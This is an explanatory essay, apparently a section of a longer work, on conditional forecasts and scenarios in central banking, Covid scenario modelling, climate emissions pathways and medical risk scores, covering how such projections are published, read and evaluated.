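The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, reviewed the practices of 25 central banks in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). About 25% of them published scenarios before the Covid pandemic, and about 45% did in 2025. Fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes around one forecast, were more common, at almost 75%. The share of banks publishing their own rate path has also risen, but at most a third of the banks used any one form of guidance about future rates in 2025.

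The 45% figure therefore can't be read as the share of central banks that publish forecasts on several rate paths. Many banks keep the main forecast's rate path in every scenario. This makes scenarios easy to compare with that forecast, but it leaves out how the bank would respond. A survey reported in Central Banking's *Most key projection models capture policy rates* found that 61.3% of central banks' economics departments included the policy rate in their main forecasting models, but only three of those published the resulting rate forecast.

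In the BIS study's model, a rise in demand adds two percentage points to inflation over two years if nothing else changes, but only one if the bank raises its rate in response. Both numbers are correct estimates of the shock's effect, under different assumptions about what the bank does.

Either number can mislead if a bank publishes it alone. Readers who see only the smaller rise may wonder why the bank needs to raise its rate, when the forecast is mild because it assumes the bank will. If they see only the larger rise, they may fear that the bank would leave inflation unchecked. The study suggests publishing both, which would give two rows for the same shock, much like Hudson's forecast for the intensive care unit.

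The second row is hard to fill in because the bank has to predict its own behaviour in a situation it hasn't faced. It usually does this with a formula estimated from past decisions, and the formula leaves out much of what a committee considers.

### Reading the Bank of England's forecast backwards

The Bank of England publishes inflation forecasts based on the interest-rate path that markets expect, which the Bank may not intend to follow. Readers can use these forecasts to infer what the Bank will do. Suppose traders expect Bank Rate, the Bank's policy rate, to average 4%, and the Bank forecasts inflation of 1.6% in two years on that path. Because the target is 2%, traders infer that the committee will set lower rates. If they know that each percentage point off the rate adds 0.4 points to inflation, they will expect an average of 3%. The next forecast, based on the new market path, will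 then show inflation of 2%, and traders will have no reason to revise their expectations.

Readers who are wrong about the effect of rates may take longer to arrive at 3%, or may never do so. If they think that each one-point rate cut adds 0.8 points to inflation, they will expect a rate of 3.5% after the first forecast, 3.25% after the second, and so on towards 3%. If they think it adds only 0.2 points, they will expect a rate of 2%, and the next forecast will show inflation of 2.4%. They will then expect 4% again, and will keep alternating between 2% and 4% unless they learn from the mistake.

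Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, called this "a convoluted fixed-point problem" in his speech *Central reservations* (2026). He said committee members knew that people would read the inflation forecast for the second and third years as a hint about rates. When inflation on the market path strayed too far from the target, they sometimes made a substantial judgemental adjustment to the forecast to send the right signal. The published forecast then combined an estimate of what would happen on the market path with a message about which path the committee wanted, and readers could not separate the two.

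Another problem with the market path is that it includes compensation for risk, so in recent years it has been higher than the rates traders said they expected. Taylor thinks that forecasts should include this compensation, because it makes borrowing more expensive, but that readers should not treat the resulting path as a prediction of Bank Rate. He argues that such high rates should have pushed forecast inflation below 2%, yet the published forecasts still ended near 2%. To reproduce those forecasts in the Bank's main model, staff had to add unexpected boosts to demand throughout the forecast period, and these boosts never came. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank repeatedly overestimated inflation and underestimated unemployment. Taylor wanted lower rates, so this diagnosis suits his case, and he accepts that later data revisions explain some of the errors. But the Bank could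 have avoided part of the problem by publishing a second row for the rates people expected.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. As Witmer and Jain summarise it, his review warned that a market path may lead a bank to publish something other than its best forecast. He recommended scenarios for four purposes:

- to compare the likely effects of alternative policy paths
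- to show the effects of outside risks, such as a jump in energy prices
- to show how a policy would perform if the committee was wrong about how the economy works
- to separate the causes of past forecast errors

The first purpose is close to publishing how inflation depends on the interest rate. The Bank of England's first scenarios served the second and third purposes more. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave a central projection that described how most of the committee thought the economy would develop. Scenarios for more persistent inflation and weaker demand then helped members consider how well different policy responses might work.

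### The report without a central forecast

A conflict in the Middle East then drove up energy prices. In April 2026 the committee kept Bank Rate at 3.75%, and the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The scenarios differed in how long energy prices stayed high and how much they raised wages and other prices, which the Bank calls second-round effects.

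| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market prices and fall back | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Similar peak, but stay higher | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

All three forecasts used the same market path for interest rates. The report dealt with the committee's possible responses separately, by applying simple rate-setting formulas to each scenario. For scenario C, the formulas gave rates well above the market path, which would bring inflation back to 2% but weaken the economy further. The formulas assume everyone knows which scenario is under way, a limitation the Bank of England acknowledged, but the committee had to set one rate before anyone knew.

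Taylor defended the missing central forecast two months later. His first argument is that staff can't construct a scenario without it. If a forecast F depends on data D and a model M, then a small change in the forecast is

dF = f_D dD + f_M dM,

where the first term is the effect of changing the data and the second is the effect of changing the model. Both changes start from some baseline, and an error in the baseline spreads to every scenario. This is a good reason for staff to calculate a baseline carefully. It doesn't show that the baseline is the most likely outcome or that the Bank has to publish it.

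Taylor's other argument is that households, firms and investors need some idea of the most likely path for inflation and rates, and that traders and commentators will provide one if the Bank doesn't. He also cites Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, who worries that people shown an odd number of scenarios will assume the middle one is the central forecast.

In the table's rows, both energy prices and second-round effects get worse from A to B to C, so readers couldn't tell how much each contributed. Taylor therefore showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. In the first year, nearly all the variation came from energy. He labelled one of the combinations missing from A, B and C "Scenario T", for traditional, because it used market prices for energy and the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects. The Bank would ordinarily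 have published it as the central forecast. The nine combinations varied only energy and second-round effects, and showing three interest-rate paths for each would have required 27 forecasts.

In *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), Bank staff later estimated weights for the scenarios by finding the mixture that came closest to the probabilities firms gave in a survey about inflation a year ahead. That mixture gave nearly two thirds of the weight to B, one third to C and almost none to A. Taylor had described A and B as fairly central and C as extreme, since C's energy prices were near the 95th percentile of what option prices implied. The weights provide a way to combine the scenarios into one forecast, which the scenarios alone don't. But they depend on whose beliefs the staff try to match, so they don't settle which scenario was most likely.

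The July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again had a central projection, with scenarios alongside it. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection, a scenario with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. For each of them, the Bank calculated what its formulas would imply for Bank Rate. In the central projection, the implied rate was close to the market path at first and somewhat lower later. It was much higher in the energy-price scenario and eventually lower in the weaker-demand scenario. The committee raised Bank Rate to 4% in November, when inflation had been 3.5% in September and was expected to reach about 5% by mid-2027.

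After trying scenarios alone, the Bank returned to a single forecast with a few conditional ones around it. Readers can now see how the rate might respond to events, but they still learn little about what would happen at a different rate.

### Whether people read a path as a promise

A common argument against publishing several rate paths is that people will treat one of them as a commitment. Some evidence supports this. In the 2010s, many central banks told the public in words that rates would stay low, sometimes on stated conditions. The BIS study finds that the public often took such guidance as unconditional. Witmer and Jain say the same of some observers in Canada, who did not expect rates to rise when inflation picked up after the pandemic. More than 55% of the banks in the BIS sample gave such guidance in the 2010s, compared with only 20% in 2025.

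Numerical paths seem to cause less trouble, perhaps because banks revise them often. The Riksbank's June 2025 press release, *Policy rate is cut to 2 per cent*, put the average policy rate for 2026 at 1.9%, down from a forecast of 2.3% three months earlier. The Riksbank and Norges Bank have also published fan charts for their own rates, which Woodford thinks make clear that the path is a forecast and not a promise.

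The most direct evidence comes from a Riksbank scenario of April 2022, which showed higher inflation than the main forecast and a policy rate that the bank might set in response. By June, inflation was close to the scenario, but the Riksbank published a different rate path from the one it had illustrated. Witmer and Jain report that financial markets reacted little. They suggest this was partly because the Riksbank had warned in its April report that its actual response might differ. But traders may have ignored the scenario, and one episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

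Traders can reason about such conditions when asked. In a Bank of England survey that Taylor cites, market participants gave the Bank Rate they expected at the end of 2026 under each of scenarios A, B and C. Their answers differed between scenarios roughly as he thought the committee's response would.

Professional readers also look for hints in the scenarios a bank chooses to publish. In June 2024 the Riksbank said it would probably cut its rate two or three times in the second half of the year. It added one scenario in which stronger inflation led it to hold off and another in which weaker inflation led to larger cuts, as Brookings' *Could the Fed replace the dot plot with scenarios* describes. A year later, MNI's *Riksbank Preview* (2025), written for traders, judged it too early for the board to signal a material chance of another cut in its main forecast and pointed to the alternative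 scenarios instead. Publishing a scenario may therefore change expectations even if the bank regards it as hypothetical. The BIS study similarly warns that if traders follow a bank's own rate path too closely, market prices will contain less independent information and the bank will find it harder to change course.

Central banks' forecasts of their own rate decisions are inaccurate, so it would be unwise to treat any path as a promise. Witmer and Jain compared the Bank of Canada's internal rate forecasts from 2000 to 2019 with what the bank later did. The forecasts had little predictive power beyond one or two quarters. This doesn't necessarily mean the bank forecast badly. A bank changes its rate to offset surprises, so a surprise can change the rate a lot even if it hardly affects inflation in the end.

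### What later outcomes can check

In January 2026 the Bank of England published its first evaluation of its own forecasts. The largest error was in August 2021, when the Bank badly underestimated inflation for late 2022. According to Taylor, staff reran their models using the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and government budgets instead of the assumed ones. These changes, together with global export prices, explained much of the error. The Bank had failed to foresee the Russian invasion of Ukraine and its effect on energy prices, but its models were better at predicting the effects of such prices.

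This is the right way to grade a conditional forecast, because it checks whether the forecast would have been accurate if its condition had held. The test is incomplete, though, because staff estimated part of the contribution from export prices after seeing how inflation had developed. Energy prices also moved so much in 2022 that a mistake about the effect of interest rates could easily have gone unnoticed.

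Herbst and colleagues assembled a much larger record, of 1,265 scenarios that Federal Reserve staff presented between 1968 and 2020. For each meeting from 2000 until the pandemic, they identified which forecast came closest to actual growth and inflation a year later. The main forecast was closest only 16% of the time, compared with about 14% for a random choice among the usual number of scenarios. Some scenarios proved apt, such as "Housing Slump" in June 2006, but none captured the size of the 2008 crisis.

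That result favours showing policymakers more than one forecast, but it doesn't mean the main forecast was nearly worthless. With six or seven alternatives spread around it, one of them will often be nearer to the outcome, and nobody knew in advance which one.

The study can't show whether forecasts on alternative rate paths were any good, because Herbst and colleagues left out every scenario that differed from the main forecast only in the policy rate or the Federal Reserve's asset purchases. Where staff had prepared a scenario both with and without a policy response, they kept only the version with the response. These choices were reasonable for a study of economic risks, but they removed the comparisons that isolate the effect of the rate.

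Including those forecasts would have helped only a little. The November 1999 table had one row for a flat policy rate and another for tighter policy. A recession began in March 2001, and the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year. Growth was far below the forecast in either row. But the rate followed neither path, so the outcome can't show whether the staff were right that tighter policy would reduce growth in 2001 by 1.4 percentage points.

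## Conditional projections in epidemics, climate and medicine

Nobody could observe what the Federal Reserve's alternative rate paths would have done, because there is only one US economy. Epidemiologists can compare fifty states that respond differently to the same epidemic, and medical researchers can compare thousands of patients, some of whom get a treatment while others don't. Climate scientists have only one planet to study, but they understand its physics better than anyone understands an economy.

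### Four Covid scenarios at a time

In December 2020, US epidemiologists set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to project the epidemic months ahead. A separate Forecast Hub already predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Boeken and colleagues note that short-term forecasts largely don't influence the outcomes they predict, because new health measures have little time to take effect. Vaccination, precautions and the virus can all change over six months, so the Scenario Hub projected what would happen under stated assumptions about them.

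Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one factor with two levels of another. In the sixth round, for example, the factors were vaccine uptake and how easily the Delta variant spread. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on every scenario and gave probabilities for each week. The Hub averaged the teams' probabilities, leaving out the extremes. The published range was wider where the teams disagreed.

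The projections influenced some of the choices they were conditional on. Two rounds in 2022 informed the US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages, so they helped determine which scenarios anyone could later check against what happened.

### Scoring the scenarios that came close

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared the 14 published rounds of projections with what happened. For 14 of the 19 scenario factors they had data on, the true value fell between the two assumed levels. But in half of the rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

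They didn't want to count wrong assumptions against the models, so they dropped the 20% of weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. In the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to the truth. This left 31% of the scenario-weeks (a scenario-week is one scenario in one week).

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
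| Outcomes inside the 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Error compared with assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error compared with four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The error here is a score that penalises both misses and wide ranges, and a ratio below 1 means the Hub did better. The Hub clearly beat an assumption of no change. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but those mostly used much newer data. Its 95% ranges were too narrow, missing about one outcome in five when they should miss one in 20. The ranges from a typical single model missed nearly three in five. The Hub identified only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

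The selection couldn't remove every wrong assumption. Howerton and colleagues found no suitable data on precautions such as distancing, so they treated both assumed levels as plausible. The government changed such precautions in the simple epidemic example, where no single forecast could be correct. The evaluation therefore provides the least information about precautions, the factor that a forecast is most likely to influence.

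Behaviour could also change in ways that no scenario specified. The sixth round's assumptions about vaccines and Delta were roughly right, but its projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues think this was partly because people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

### Right for the wrong reason

A projection can also match the outcome because two errors cancel. Suppose a model projects 1,200 hospital admissions in a state if 50% of people get vaccinated. Only 40% do, and there are 1,200 admissions. With 50% vaccinated, there would have been 900. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and outcome into two parts:

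projection − outcome = model error + effect of the wrong assumption

1,200 − 1,200 = (1,200 − 900) + (900 − 1,200).

The projection looks perfect, but the model overestimated admissions by 300.

Nobody observes the 900, but data from other states may help to estimate it. A researcher can fit a curve to vaccination and admissions across all the states and read off the value at 50%. Or she can rerun the model with each state's actual vaccination rate and study how its errors vary with that rate. Howerton and Lessler tried both methods on 50 simulated places where they knew the truth. Both methods estimated the models' errors better than scoring only the closest scenarios, which gave biased results. They now recommend the 2023 approach only when neither of the other two is possible.

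However, their simulation set vaccination rates at random, and real states don't. If states that expected a bad winter vaccinated more people, the curve would understate the effect of vaccination, just as the central bank's records made high interest rates seem to cause inflation. Rerunning a model is also difficult because its developers must ignore everything they have learned since.

Comparing states also can't test a conditional projection if no state met its condition. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that compared three vaccine policies. If the virus escaped immunity quickly, the Hub projected 931,000 hospital admissions with no vaccine recommendation, and about 104,000 fewer with a recommendation for everyone. The country recommended vaccines for everyone, so no state's outcomes could test the projections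 for the other two policies.

Deaths fell inside the 95% ranges about as often as they should have, but the main wave peaked in August 2024, while every scenario projected a midwinter peak. Loo and colleagues stress that the projections were for comparing vaccine policies, not for forecasting the year. That is a fair defence if an error affects all the policies equally. The timing error may not have, because the scenarios assumed that the new vaccine would arrive in September, too late for anyone who fell ill in August.

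*Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the next round, which did vary the timing of vaccination. Starting in late June instead of mid-August reduced admissions by an estimated 15,000, with a range from 3,000 more admissions to 33,000 fewer.

### Warming for each emissions pathway

Climate modellers don't know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so they project the warming for several emissions pathways. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that these pathways are chosen to span a wide range of plausible futures.

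Climate is nearly ideal for conditional forecasts. A projection may persuade governments to cut emissions, but it can't change how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, warming is forecast-invariant given emissions. A projection conditional on a policy, such as a carbon tax, would be harder to defend, because people's response to the tax could depend on the projection they had read.

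Researchers can also use physics to check projections whose assumed emissions never occurred. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather, Gavin Schmidt and two colleagues compared 17 old projections with later temperatures. They also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. If a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, and the world then had 1 unit and warmed by 0.6°C, both amount to 0.6°C per unit. The model overestimated the warming only because its assumed forcing was too high. Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming before correcting for forcing, and 14 did afterward. The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is less certain for pathways far above anything observed so far.

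### Whether pathways should have probabilities

When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000, it deliberately gave no probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that planners need to know how likely each scenario is, and will make their own, worse-informed guesses if the experts don't provide estimates. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't yet made, so their probabilities aren't like those of physical quantities. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme later added that people may change their emissions in response to the forecast.

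An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake.

| Pathway | Chance of more than 3°C | Probability at first | Probability after an alarming forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low emissions | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Medium emissions | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| High emissions | 90% | 20% | 5% |

With the first set of probabilities, the overall chance of more than 3°C is about 40%. If publishing that figure leads governments to cut emissions, the chance falls to 25%. The three conditional chances are still correct, but publishing the overall forecast has made it wrong.

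Governments choosing emissions together can do without probabilities for the emissions pathways, since they are deciding which pathway to take. A port planning a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so it needs to know how likely each pathway is. It could estimate these probabilities itself, but Schneider was right that it would probably do so badly. The best compromise is to publish the probabilities separately, with a date, so that readers can replace them without discarding the projections.

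Modellers have to judge likelihood to some extent when they choose which pathways to include. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) set out new pathways for CMIP7, the latest international comparison of climate models, which will inform the next IPCC report. They dropped the highest pathway, SSP5-8.5, a successor to RCP8.5. Their reason, quoted by Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*, was that such high emissions had "become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy.

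The change set off an argument about the old pathway's purpose. Pielke, a longstanding critic of its use, calls the old pathway a "reference scenario" in his newsletter The Honest Broker, and notes that the new highest pathway is meant only for exploration. Researchers measure other futures against a reference, so its plausibility matters. Gavin Schmidt (2026), on the modellers' side, replies in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that every round of model comparisons has had new scenarios and that updating them is normal. Schmidt is right that replacing a pathway doesn't show that its projected warming was wrong. But Pielke objects to how people used the old pathway, and updating it doesn't address that.

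The new range is still wide. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 and that even the lowest pathway no longer stays below 1.5°C. PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) advises Dutch planners to keep using both ends of their existing national scenarios.

### One risk or two

Most medical risk scores give each patient a single number, based on past patients who received the usual treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a score can predict well and still harm patients.

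In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live at least six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but radiotherapy works better on those tumours. Suppose these are the chances of surviving six months:

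| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Because the hospital has treated everyone, the model predicts 60% survival for patients who gain nothing from treatment and 40% for those who benefit. If the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, it treats only those who gain nothing. With equal numbers in each group, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

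The AUC, a common measure of how well such models perform, would make this look like a success. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive instead of the predicted 40%. But if the hospital then retrained the model, it would predict 20% survival for these patients and 60% for the others. Those forecasts are self-consistent, yet patients with fast-growing tumours would still go without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed any treatment in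 a way that affected outcomes.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model divides untreated people into two equally large groups, one with a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk. If doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

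The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. But doctors do use scores to guide treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a starker example, of a patient whose doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts she will die.

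The remedy is to show doctors both columns of the radiotherapy table. They would then treat only fast-growing tumours, and overall survival would stay at 50% with half as many treatments. Some tools already work like this, such as PREDICT Breast, a British website that shows a woman's chance of surviving breast cancer after surgery alone and with each additional treatment.

A hospital can't see what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, but a randomised trial can measure outcomes with and without treatment across similar patients. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

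### Assigning predictions at random

Before building a model, a hospital might want to know whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing this by assigning "yes" or "no" predictions at random and comparing the two groups' outcomes. A chi-squared test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

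If the outcome occurs with probability a after "no" and b after "yes", they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. For probabilities of 40% and 60%, that is 48 cases in each group. For 50% and 52%, it is about 4,800. These numbers are too low for a reliable test, because the formula sets the expected result right at the threshold for significance. A real effect would therefore pass only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many cases.

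In simulations, including some based on medical records with artificial effects added, the test found large effects easily and missed small ones. Gower-Winter and Krempl's only real data came from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of a page. They treated the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't a forecast, so this result shows that the test can work on real records, but it doesn't show that medical predictions change outcomes.

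The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. In the school example, both groups would have a 50% pass rate. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can't rule out an influence when people react in different ways.

### Checking the other branch, and reading it as a forecast

Medicine has the best way to check a projection of what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, because trials can assign treatments at random. Epidemiologists can use evidence from other states, but those states chose their own policies. Climate scientists rely on physics to apply results from one pathway to another. All three fields can check how well a model predicts outcomes under a condition in general, but none can observe the outcome that didn't occur.

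Better checks don't stop people from reading one conditional projection as the forecast. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid if nobody took any precautions. They called that condition unlikely, but critics later cited the figure as a failed prediction. Hausfather and colleagues report that when the highest emissions pathway was retired, the US president responded by declaring the United Nations' projections "WRONG!"

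In both cases, people mistook the most alarming scenario for the forecast. This confusion is harder to notice in medicine, because a single risk score is the patient's risk under one scenario, the usual treatment, but is not labeled that way. The Pittsburgh model's scores for patients with asthma are an example.

Leaving out a baseline scenario may make readers slightly less likely to treat one scenario as the forecast. In *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, Matthew Dahlhausen (2026) notes that the new climate pathways have no baseline and instead represent different amounts of climate policy. But one of them assumes current policy and leads to about 2.9°C of warming, and readers who want a single number will probably choose it.

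Readers can keep a projection's conditions in mind more easily if they can observe whether those conditions hold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) gave two scenarios, one in which no variant with substantial immune escape emerges and one in which a variant with moderate immune escape may become dominant. A hospital can follow variant reports during the summer to see which scenario it should use.
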